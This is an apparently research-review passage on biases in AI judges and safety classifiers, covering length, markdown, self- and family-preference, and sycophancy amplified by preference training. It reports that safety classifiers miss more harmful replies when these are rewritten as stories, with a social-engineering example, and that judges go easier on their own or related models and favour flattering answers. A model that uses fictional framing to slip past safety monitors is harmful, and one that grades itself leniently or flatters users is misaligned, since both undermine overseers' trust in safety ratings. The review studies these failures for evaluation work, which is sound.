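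In this test, one of the two worked examples in the judges' prompt paired an answer with a longer rewording of it and gave "Tie" as the correct verdict. A judge without that hint might be more sensitive to length. Rewording could also strengthen a claim. In the chemtrail tweets, "The evidence is clear" became "The evidence is irrefutable", and a judge could reasonably consider the more emphatic falsehood less safe.

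Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, tested whether long refusals get better harm scores than short ones. One version of their model refused in 17 words on average and another in 71, but both averaged 1.09 on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5. Padding a short refusal did not improve its score either. This is weak evidence against a preference for length, because 96% of the refusals already had the best possible score, which padding could not improve.

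The mild preference for brevity may arise in the same way as the preference for apologies. A refusal can be short, while a reply that complies with a dangerous request usually has to include details. In Zhang and colleagues' data, longer replies tended to be more harmful. A judge that had learned to associate short replies with safety would score padded replies slightly lower, though neither study tested this explanation.

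Length may matter more when judges pick the better reply. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of replies to clinical cases, found that replies that won pairwise comparisons were generally longer than those that lost, but tended to score lower on the criteria most critical to safety. The study did not vary length on its own, so the longer replies may have won for other reasons.

### Length in ratings of general quality

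Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured preferences for length and formatting in five judges of general answer quality. To test length, Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 50 short answers to questions covering maths, coding, factual knowledge, creative writing and following instructions. Gemini then expanded the answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts. The extra words were mostly filler, so the right verdict was a tie between the short and long versions.

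Soumik reports scores from −1 to 1, which are net win rates in another form, so +0.44 appears below as 44%.

| Judge | Longer answer: net win rate (%) | Complete answer chosen over a cut one (%) | Markdown: net win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44 | 88 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 100 | 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 | 100 | 72 |
| GPT-4o | −4 | 96 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 | 100 | 68 |

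Three judges clearly preferred longer answers. The negative figures for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 reflect differences of only two and six pairs, respectively, so they are weak evidence of a preference for shorter answers.

In 16 of the 50 pairs, the version meant to be longer was shorter than the original, so Soumik scored each verdict by the answers' actual lengths. Parts of the paper still contain the claim that every judge preferred concise answers, which came from an earlier analysis based on each answer's position instead of its length.

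The middle column of the table comes from a control in which the longer answer is better. Soumik took 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, and cut each one off at the end of a sentence, keeping about 40% of its length. A judge that responds to quality should choose the complete answer here and call a tie on the padded pairs. A judge that responds only to length will choose the longer answer in both tests, and one that responds to neither will do no better than chance in either.

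The control is most informative about GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Their results on the padded pairs could have reflected a bias against long answers or an inability to distinguish the two answers, but they chose the complete answer at least 96% of the time. For the other three judges, a preference for length and a preference for completeness would both favor the complete answer, so the control can't separate them. Llama 3.3 70B failed to choose the complete answer in 3 of the 25 pairs, which a judge that followed length alone would not have done. The test was also fairly easy, since the incomplete answer was missing more than half of the text.

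A test of length bias in harm judges needs a control in which the shorter reply is safer. For example, one reply could give full instructions for making a poison, and a shortened copy could stop before the essential step. A good judge should rate the shortened copy as safer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested only padding, so their result doesn't show whether judges' ratings change when extra length adds dangerous detail.

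The newest judges of general quality tend to penalise padding. Lukassen and colleagues used 500 maths and science questions from CALM, each with a clearer and a less clear answer, and had GPT-4 Turbo pad one of the two with redundant sentences. Padding the clearer answer made the five judges from 2026 choose it 10 to 19 percentage points less often. GPT-6.1 Sol's rate fell from 94% to 75%. Padding the less clear answer did not make these judges choose it more often, but GPT-3.5 Turbo chose either answer more often when it was padded.

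These judges were prompted not to let length influence them, so either the instruction failed or they penalized something other than length. One padded answer begins "The magazine, interestingly enough, is priced at exactly half the cost of the book." As with the emotional rewrites, such phrases can obscure what was originally the clearer answer, so some of the penalty may be deserved.

It is hard to say how much of the difference from Soumik's results comes from the newer models and how much from the tests. Soumik used a minimal basic prompt and let judges call a tie, while the CALM tests made them choose a winner. But GPT-4o was close to neutral in both studies, which suggests that the models account for at least some of the difference.

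Reward models also differ in how they respond to length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on pairs of right and wrong answers to maths problems, one much longer than the other. Four picked the right answer more often when it was the concise one. An 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model from AllenAI, for example, was 81% accurate when the right answer was concise and 56% when it was verbose. The fifth, an older type of model called DeBERTa, was 50% accurate when the right answer was concise and 84% when it was verbose. A team therefore can't assume even the direction of a length effect without testing its own judge.

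### Markdown and plain prose

Chatbots often format their answers with markdown, which adds headings, bold type and bullet points. Soumik gave the same five judges 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose, and showed each pair in both orders. Four judges strongly favored markdown, with net win rates from 40% to 76%, while GPT-4o favored it only slightly. Claude Sonnet 4 did not favor padded answers but strongly favored markdown, so a judge without a length bias may still have a formatting bias.

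To find out whether people shared this preference, Soumik and a volunteer each compared the two versions of 30 answers. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the judges chose it in the following shares of the same pairs:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97%
- Gemini 2.5 Flash: 90%
- Claude Sonnet 4: 83%
- Llama 3.3 70B: 73%
- GPT-4o: 53%

Llama 3.3 70B differed from the two people more than these figures show. When it didn't choose markdown, it usually called a tie, and it chose prose in only 3% of pairs. Its net preference for markdown was therefore 70 points, compared with 14 for the people and 13 for GPT-4o.

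Two annotators are very few, particularly when one is the paper's author, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce. The comparison is good evidence that not every reader shares the Gemini models' near-unanimous preference, but it doesn't establish how often people in general prefer markdown.

The preference for markdown also depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time for maths questions, where a step-by-step layout may well help. For creative writing, Gemini's net preference for markdown fell to 25% and Claude's to zero, while GPT-4o had a 45% net preference for prose. Each figure is based on only ten questions. A moral argument is probably closer to an essay than to a maths solution, but applying either result to ethical questions would be risky because Soumik's pairs included none.

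### Harmful replies retold as stories

The rewriting experiment by Eiras and colleagues offers some evidence about the effect of formatting on harm ratings, and it suggests that genre matters more. They tested four safety classifiers from 2024 on 100 replies, half of them harmful. Mistral's Nemo model rewrote each reply in three styles, with instructions to keep its keywords and information. The table shows how many of the 50 harmful replies each classifier missed, then how many of the 50 harmless ones it wrongly flagged.

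| Classifier | Missed: original | Missed: bullet points | Missed: news report | Missed: story | Wrongly flagged: original | Wrongly flagged: story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 | 5 | 2 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

With bullet points, each of the four classifiers made one or two fewer errors in total. This could easily be chance, although all four improved.

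Stories increased the share of harmful replies that judges missed, by 24 percentage points for HarmBench, 20 for ShieldGemma and 10 for WildGuard. (The paper's text gives WildGuard's rise as 12 points, but the rates it reports are 2% and 12%.) There were only 50 harmful replies, so each one changes the rate by two points. HarmBench and ShieldGemma probably did get worse, but WildGuard's rise is less certain. Even if no reply went from missed to caught, McNemar's test on its five extra misses would give a p-value of about 0.06.

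The three classifiers that missed more harm also raised fewer false alarms, so part of the effect was a general shift towards calling stories safe. HarmBench labelled 55 of the original replies unsafe but only 39 of the stories. It also became worse at telling harmful text from harmless text, because it made 12 fewer correct detections but only 4 fewer false alarms. Llama Guard 3 became slightly more likely to label stories unsafe.

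Adding an apology before harmful text leaves that text unchanged, but rewriting it as a story can hide the harmful content. One original reply lists ways for terrorists to infiltrate a government agency, under bold headings such as "Social engineering", which it describes as manipulating people into giving up passwords. In the story version, a soft-spoken stranger tells an employee "I've forgotten my password" and asks for help. The story still contains the method, but presents it as a character's action amid wolves, shadows and whispers. A classifier that relies on signs such as numbered steps or direct instructions has far fewer of them to detect, and has to infer what a reader could learn from the scene. The error analysis in *GLiGuard* (2026) suggests a similar problem with harmful requests, where long and elaborate fiction seemed to dilute the signs of harm.

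Presenting a text as fiction can also change its effects. A news report that a minister poisoned a reservoir may spread a false belief, while a short story about the same minister usually doesn't claim that this happened. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's definition of toxicity exempts abuse of fictional targets, so a judge that follows it should treat an insult to an invented character differently from an insult to a real person. But a trick for obtaining passwords works just as well when learned from a novel, so genre should make little difference to that kind of harm unless the story leaves out or blurs the useful part.

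Rewriting the replies as stories may have made the harmful detail in some of them vaguer. The human labels in Eiras and colleagues' study were almost identical before and after the rewriting, but they recorded only whether a reply was harmful. A reply could become much less useful to a criminal and still count as harmful. In that case, labeling it safe might have been partly justified for a classifier with a cutoff. Asking people to rate how much usable detail each version contains would show whether this happened.

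Length may also have contributed, since the researchers did not keep the stories as short as the originals. To separate these explanations, someone could extract the instructions from each story that a classifier missed and give them to the classifier as a plain list. If the classifier then catches the harm, the story contained the dangerous information and the way it was told hid it. Padding the original reply to the story's length, without turning it into fiction, would show how much of the effect came from length alone.

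## Similarity to the judge's own writing

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own text higher than the quality warrants. Command R may have shown it in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's safety experiment, where it favored the longer answers, perhaps for its own wording rather than their length. Family preference is the same tendency toward text by a related model, usually one from the same developer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes it as a conflict of interest when a model rates the safety of its own family. Most of the evidence concerns general quality or medical answers, but one child-safety benchmark study checked for the problem in harm ratings.

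### Three explanations

A judge might vote for its own answer because that answer is better, but it shows self-preference if it does so because it recognises the text as its own or because it rates predictable text more highly.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, trace the first two explanations to papers from 2024. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, studied news summaries and found that the better judges were at identifying their own text, the more strongly they favored it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, attributed the effect to familiarity because judges favored low-perplexity text.

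Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a particular model. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and

perplexity = e^(−average natural logarithm of the probabilities of the text's tokens).

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. If the model gave every token a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2, and if it gave every token one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, because it would have chosen similar words. A judge that favors predictable text will therefore tend to favor its own writing. It should also favor equally predictable text by other writers, unlike a judge that favors text because it recognises its own writing.

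The third explanation is that the judge's own answers may be better. A strong model that writes the better answer 90% of the time should pick its own answer 90% of the time. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) accounts for this by subtracting a "gold" judgment of each answer's quality from the judge's own score. The difference can show that a judge overrates its own answers, but not whether it would have overrated anyone else's answers to the same questions.

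### Comparing one failure with another

Suppose a model gets a maths problem wrong and then has to judge two answers to it. It may well vote for the wrong one, whoever wrote it, because it doesn't know how to solve the problem. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this:

1. Several models answer the same questions, and an answer key or a separate set of judges decides which of two answers is better.
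2. The researchers keep the questions on which the judge's own answer lost to a reference answer.
3. The judge compares its failed answer with the reference answer, in both orders. The researchers record the probability that it votes for its own.
4. They replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that also lost to that reference, and repeat the comparison.
5. They subtract the second probability from the first and average the differences.

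excess = probability of voting for its own failed answer − probability of voting for another model's failed answer

If the judge is merely confused, the two probabilities should be about the same. The table gives some results as percentages. The fourth column is the third column minus the published excess.

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own failed answer | Votes for another model's failed answer | Excess (points) |
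|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | General instructions | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reading comprehension | 33.5 | 41.1 | −7.6 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2 | 70.0 | −22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | General instructions | 22.3 | 10.4 | +11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths | 54.1 | 34.1 | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple-choice knowledge | 65.4 | 42.1 | +23.3 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own worse answers half the time, but it chose other models' worse answers just as often, so it was probably guessing. Qwen2.5-32B chose its own worse answers much less often, but still more often than it chose other models' worse answers. Without this comparison, a team choosing between the two judges would have wrongly concluded that the smaller one was more biased toward its own writing.

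In the paper's results, the control removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, although the abstract's wording suggests that this share survived. Averaging the relative reductions for every task except news summaries gives exactly 89.6%, and the paper's conclusion gives the remaining share as 10.4%.

That average makes self-preference look rarer than it is. Llama 3.1 8B's fall from 33.5% to −7.6% counts as a 123% reduction, which offsets smaller reductions such as Qwen2.5-32B's 47%. About half of the 54 combinations of judge and task still had a statistically significant excess.

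The control also has a weakness, because it matches answers by whether they lost and not by how convincing they were. Llama 3.1 8B's negative excess probably means that the other models' wrong answers were more persuasive than its own. If so, the subtraction removes too much. This is a particular concern for the news summaries, where GPT-4's summaries competed with those of later models such as DeepSeek-V3, and where GPT-5, not people, decided which were worse. When Roytburg and colleagues ran a stricter version, using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, the two largest Qwen judges still favored their own answers.

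### Medical answers with the names hidden

Self-preference also appears in much newer judges. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question from best (1) to worst (8), without seeing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

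rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the judge that wrote it.

All eight judges rank the same answer, so a model doesn't get a high rank bias just by writing well. The table's two columns of average ranks follow from the published win rates and biases.

| Judge | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank from the other judges | Rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.74 | 4.68 | +2.94 |
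| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.44 | 3.66 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.84 | 4.08 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.04 | 2.01 | +0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 5.89 | 6.62 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.02 | 4.70 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.81 | 4.46 | +0.65 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.68 | 7.00 | +0.32 |

Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The other judges ranked GPT-5.6 Sol's answers about average, but Sol usually put them first or second. Claude Opus 5's bias looks moderate because the other judges already placed its answers second on average, which left it only about one place to gain. Qwen3.5-122B favored its own answers even though it ranked them near the bottom, because the other judges ranked them lower still.

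The bias was about the same (1.26 places) when the judges had no written criteria. It was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, when they ranked simulated consultations with patients.

These results don't show that the judges were wrong. A model that favors long medical answers with many sources will probably write such answers and rank them highly, and it might rank a similar answer by another model just as highly. That would be a difference in standards rather than favor for its own work. The physicians' review is unfinished, so it is unclear whether Sol or the other seven judges came closer to expert opinion.

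### Authorship labels

Ansari and colleagues repeated the test on 200 questions, this time naming each answer's author. The average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so the judges evidently didn't need names to favor their own answers. A judge might still recognize its own answers by their style.

Chae and colleagues had ten models choose story elements from the same fixed list of 200 sentences, so that none could recognise its own phrasing. Each model made thirty selections of 20 elements, and the models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. Each model's choices were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the source of a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

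With no labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. The overall preference disappeared when the researchers controlled for selection quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. There was also no significant effect in an analysis of all ten judges that let the size of the preference vary by judge.

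The researchers then told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Scores were 0.43 points higher with the first label than with the second, whether or not the label was true. Most judges raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. With research proposals, the label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered scores for feasibility.

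Labels mattered here but not in the medical study, possibly because a judge shown the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" may not know that the name is its own, whereas "your own selection" is unambiguous. The medical judges also had eight full answers to compare, which gave them much more information than a label. Whatever the reason, telling a judge that it wrote a text is an avoidable risk, and it can easily happen when a model drafts a reply and then has to check "your previous answer" for harm.

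### Predictable text and model families

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested both family preference and the perplexity explanation. Models from four older open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) answered 194 general questions, and judges from each family compared the answers in pairs. No judge graded its own answers.

An obvious way to measure family preference is to ask whether a judge votes for its own family more often than for the others. This makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost unbiased, largely because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. Awuni and colleagues instead compared different judges' support for the same family:

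family lift = support from the judge of the same family − average support from the other judges

The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 7.6 points more support than the other judges did (49.7% against 42.1%), although 49.7% looks impartial on its own. The gap was also 7.6 points for Qwen, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. The effect didn't shrink when the researchers controlled for human judgments of quality on a subset of the pairs, although the two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the items they labelled.

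The judges also named a different winner in 55% of pairs when the order changed. The researchers counted those pairs as ties, which may have hidden some family preference.

Text from a judge's own family was much more predictable to it, with an average log probability of −0.69 per token (a perplexity of about 2), compared with −1.38 (about 4) for text from other families. When the researchers added predictability to their statistical model, the coefficient for family preference fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. This fits the perplexity explanation but doesn't prove that predictability caused the preference. Shared training could make a text both easier for a judge to predict and closer to its standard for a good answer. A better test would vary a text's predictability while keeping its quality the same.

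### Objective criteria

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether clear criteria reduce a judge's favoritism toward its own answers. They used requirements that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. For requirements that an answer had failed, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own answers with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.

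With instructions of this kind, eleven of twelve judges were more lenient toward their own failures, but the difference was statistically clear for only two. With computer code, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. But it judged 97% of all the code tests correctly, so it made few mistakes in total. Its own failures may also have come from misunderstandings that it repeated as a judge. The ratio doesn't adjust for difficulty, although Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for it.

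On HealthBench, which grades medical chats against criteria written by people, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals were more vulnerable to it than those about accuracy, which is a concern for harm ratings because a missed referral can be dangerous. GPT-5 was more lenient toward its own failures, but Llama 4 Maverick was harsher on its own than on those of unrelated models.

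### Harm ratings

The most direct evidence about harm comes from *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 500 prompts about risks to children, such as grooming and emotional dependence on a chatbot. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 judge the replies, and the benchmark also tests these three models.

The researchers first calculated each model's failure rate under each judge and found no strong pattern of judges favoring models from their own family. But some judges are stricter than others, which can hide a modest preference in such a comparison. The researchers then ran a regression on 7,489 individual verdicts that controlled for each judge's strictness and each model's general quality. In this analysis, judges were more lenient toward their own family, with a coefficient of −0.350 in log-odds.

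The odds of an "unacceptable" verdict were about 30% lower when the judge and the model were related. For example, if an unrelated judge had a 30% chance of marking a reply unacceptable, an equally strict related judge would have about a 23% chance. The published p-value is tiny but probably overstates the certainty, because each reply appears up to three times in the data.

Differences between the models were much larger than the family effect. GPT-5.4's coefficient relative to Claude Opus 4.6 was 1.834, about five times as large, and the ranking stayed broadly the same after the adjustment. As a judge, Claude Opus 4.6 supplies 70% of the final score, a weight the researchers chose because it gave the best agreement with human ratings. When they removed Opus from the panel, its own replies still had a relatively low failure rate. But the regression covered only five of the seven models and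 left out Claude Fable 5, which had the benchmark's lowest failure rate and belongs to the same family as the main judge.

### When the judge and the model are related

The simplest precaution is to use a judge unrelated to the model that wrote the text. Models from different companies can still be related, since developers also train models on text that another company's model wrote or selected. A jury of models from several families reduces the influence of any one judge but doesn't remove it.

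If a related judge is the only practical choice for most of the grading, an unrelated judge can grade a sample of the same replies. Suppose a judge related to model A marks 10% of A's replies and 20% of model B's as harmful, while an unrelated judge marks 18% and 22%. The related judge is more lenient by 8 points for A but by only 2 points for B, so it gives A an extra advantage of 6 points. The related judge's verdicts alone couldn't have shown this, since A might really be safer.

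The checker should then ask people to rate the replies on which the judges disagree, without telling them who wrote each one. The checker can also use the control that compares failures, by collecting replies to the same requests from model A and from unrelated models, and choosing ones that people consider harmful and similarly severe. If the related judge misses 15% of the harmful replies in both groups, it is weak but not biased toward A. If it misses 15% of A's and 5% of the others', it is probably more lenient toward A.

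A judge's leniency toward a model from the same developer may have nothing to do with style. If the developer has trained both models to treat a helpline number as a sufficient response to a suicidal user, the model will write such replies and the judge will pass them. Rewording the replies or hiding their source won't reveal this mistake, so people still need to rate the replies.

A team publishing a comparison should disclose any relationship between a judge and the models being compared, and give the results with and without the related judge. If removing that judge reverses the order of two models, the results don't establish which is safer.

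## Which biases come from human raters

Asking people to check a judge's verdicts helps only if those people don't share its biases. Judges are trained partly on human choices, so raters who liked long, flattering or confident answers could have passed on those preferences. This seems to have happened with some cues but not others. Nearly all the evidence comes from ratings of general answer quality rather than harm or ethics.

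### Three routes and how to tell them apart

A judge might copy a preference from human raters, or training might turn a slight preference among raters into a strong one. The preference might also come from another source, such as the text the model learned from before it was trained on ratings, or the wording of its rubric.

| Route | People comparing isolated pairs | Choices in the training data | The judge |
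|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Prefer the cue | Favour the cue | Prefers the cue about as much as people do |
| Enlargement | Slightly prefer the cue | Slightly favour the cue | Prefers the cue much more than people do |
| Another source | Don't prefer the cue | Give the cue no advantage | Prefers the cue anyway |

A cue may merely be correlated with the responses raters approve of, without being the reason they approve, so researchers need to check the training data as well as the raters. The most direct test would be to change the labels or the base model (the model a developer starts from) and train again.

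Counting how often a reward model chooses each answer can make it seem to amplify a human bias that it has only copied. Suppose that, for every answer, 55% of raters prefer the bulleted version. A reward model that learned this perfectly would score the bulleted version slightly higher each time, so it would choose that version in 100% of pairs, even though its preference was no stronger than the raters'.

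### How training enlarges a leaning

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a weak preference for agreement can grow when developers train a chat model on a reward model's scores. In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's score, and β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. If every answer that agrees with a user's false belief scores Δ points more than every answer that corrects it, then

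odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × e^(βΔ).

If raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a Δ of about 0.2. A model that agreed half the time before training would then agree 73% of the time with β at 5, and 88% with β at 10. A model that agreed only 1% of the time would still agree less than 3% of the time with β at 5, so the raters' preference has the most effect where the model was close to evenly split. If raters slightly preferred corrections, the same process would make agreement rarer.

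Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, the models scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest score, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The average scores therefore predicted whether agreement would rise or fall, but the researchers didn't trace the reward models' preferences back to human raters.

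It also concerned what a chat model writes, not how the model judges. Many prompted judges are chat models with this kind of training. It is plausible that a model trained to write agreeable answers also learns to rate them highly, but that is untested here.

The idea that raters are partly responsible goes back at least to 2023, when Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that both people and preference models sometimes preferred a convincing answer that endorsed a user's mistake to a correct answer. Some kinds of sycophancy also increased as the researchers selected more strongly for answers that the preference model behind Claude 2 scored highly.

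Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied how assertive answers were. Assertiveness distorted people's ratings of errors, and people preferred the more assertive answers. The paper also found preliminary evidence that training on human preferences increases assertiveness disproportionately, which would enlarge the raters' bias. But people aren't always swayed. Lee and colleagues' raters graded hedged answers about as accurately as plain ones, perhaps because those questions had definite right answers.

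### Five features compared

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared people with judges on five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, vagueness and flattery. For each feature, they used 100 questions and made pairs of answers with RATE's double rewriting. The flattery questions expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and the flattering answers validated that opinion and echoed the user's language. The vagueness questions were about research on language technology, where a reader needs specifics.

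Each pair had three raters, who were paid crowdworkers for four of the features and the authors for vagueness. The team also tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference collection, and three prompted judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

On average across the five features, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with being chosen by people (−0.12) and positively with being chosen by a strong reward model (+0.36). The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs.

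| Feature | People choosing it (%) | Reward models choosing it (%) | Pairs with unanimous raters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | about 90 | 90 | 42 |
| Flattery | about 50 | slightly lower than people | 22 |
| Length | 34 | 60 | 16 |
| Jargon | 21 | 48 | 32 |
| Vagueness | much lower than reward models | about 61 | 57 |

The last column follows from the published agreement rates, which leave out pairs where the raters tied or split three ways. Three people flipping coins would all agree 25% of the time. On length and flattery, the raters agreed with each other no more often than that, so even an excellent judge would often have disagreed with the majority. Some of the 39.4% is therefore noise in the human verdicts. Noise can't explain the gap on length, though, because random votes would have pulled the human figure towards 50%, not down to 34%.

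The team also examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. For length, vagueness and flattery, the correlation with the recorded choices was about the same as in the isolated pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat these choices as human, but researchers built some of the pairs with the help of language models, so the data is an imperfect record of what people like.

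The preference for **structure** is consistent with models copying human raters. People and reward models both chose the structured answer about 90% of the time, and they disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. The rate in the training data was only 65.5%, but people's preference rose by the same amount as the models' once structure was the main difference between the answers, so the rise doesn't show that the models enlarged the bias. Some prompted judges may favor structure more than people do, as the Gemini models did with markdown in Soumik's small comparison.

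**Length** bias seems to come from a source other than human raters. People usually chose the shorter answer, and the training choices probably didn't favor longer answers either, yet the reward models chose the longer answer 60% of the time. Length was also one of the features on which the prompted judges differed most from people. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that models learned to treat length as a sign of thoroughness. That may be right, but if the models had learned this from these ratings, longer answers should have been chosen more often in the sample.

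**Vagueness** shows the same pattern as length in both reward models and prompted judges. The human evidence is weaker because the raters were the authors, who knew what they were testing for, although they agreed with each other more than the crowdworkers did.

**Jargon** is the hardest bias to assign to one of the three routes. The reward models were almost neutral about it, while people clearly disliked it. The training data slightly favored jargon, possibly because raters preferred knowledgeable answers, which tend to contain technical terms. Enlargement is the closest route, but the preference was in the recorded choices and probably not in the raters' tastes. The main failure was that the models didn't learn how much people dislike unnecessary jargon.

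The reward models chose **flattering** answers slightly less often than people did, which is consistent with copying human preferences. The prompted judges chose them 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The developers of the prompted judges don't publish their preference data, so we can't tell whether training amplified a human preference or the bias came from elsewhere. The reward models' results show that training on preference data doesn't have to produce a stronger preference for flattery than people have.

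### Agreement with moral claims

Larger datasets also suggest that people only weakly prefer agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined the answers people chose in three preference datasets. They had Gemini 3 Flash score how strongly each answer agreed with the user, and checked whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table gives the share of pairs in which people chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

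| Collection | All claims (points) | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims (points) | Contested moral or interpersonal claims (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +3.4 | +14.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +23.4 | +19.6 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | −2.3 | +3.3 |

In all three collections, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. When people favoured the more agreeable answer, the user was often right, so many of those choices were reasonable. But a reward model trained on them could still learn to reward agreement itself.

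The large figures for moral claims on Chatbot Arena are more worrying. Its voters are ordinary users who compare answers to their own questions, so they may have been rewarding answers that took their side. This would fit a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that the preference for agreement is stronger when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers. Community Alignment's annotators, who were recruited in five countries for a study of differences in values, showed almost no such preference. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and the raters were choosing the answer they preferred, not the more ethical one.

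### Preferences that no rater expressed

A reward model can inherit preferences from its base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models trained from Llama and Gemma on the same ratings with the same settings. Each model scored single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama version gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and independence, while the Gemma version favoured words about love and relationships.

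On the Skywork data, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed open. On another dataset, training on about 100,000 pairs removed most of the gap, although a reward model based on Qwen still differed from both at that point. The base models showed the same difference before any preference training.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used reward models from the same two families, also trained on Skywork, so the base model could plausibly explain some of their preference for length or vagueness. But Christian and colleagues studied values expressed in single words and didn't test length or vagueness. A better test would measure those preferences in several base models before and after identical training.

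Rubrics can introduce preferences too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate" the user's views, and the social harmony rubric called for avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. The team then trained a small Llama model using a judge with each rubric, and compared the result with training on a rubric that rewarded the opposite value.

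After 1,000 steps, the models trained for the 20 chosen values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for the models trained for the opposite values. After ten steps, the gap was 0.3 points. The effect is modest, and the team chose these values because they seemed likely to produce it. Twenty values picked at random had mixed effects. Still, a rubric for ethical quality that gives credit for kindness or support could reward agreement even if no human rater did.

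### Comparing many features at once

The Bridge method, from Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, estimates which features account for differences between human and model ratings. It assumes that

judge's score = b × human score + g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + …

where each x is the amount of some feature, such as bold text, and each g measures how much more the judge favours that feature than people do. A negative g means that people favour it more. The human score is hidden, so the method first calculates the judge's score from the probabilities it gives to each possible verdict. It then finds the values of b and g that best predict the human ratings.

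For example, suppose b is 1 and the g for bold text is 0.5. If people like two answers equally but one has one standard deviation more bold text, and ties aren't allowed, the judge would choose that answer about 62% of the time.

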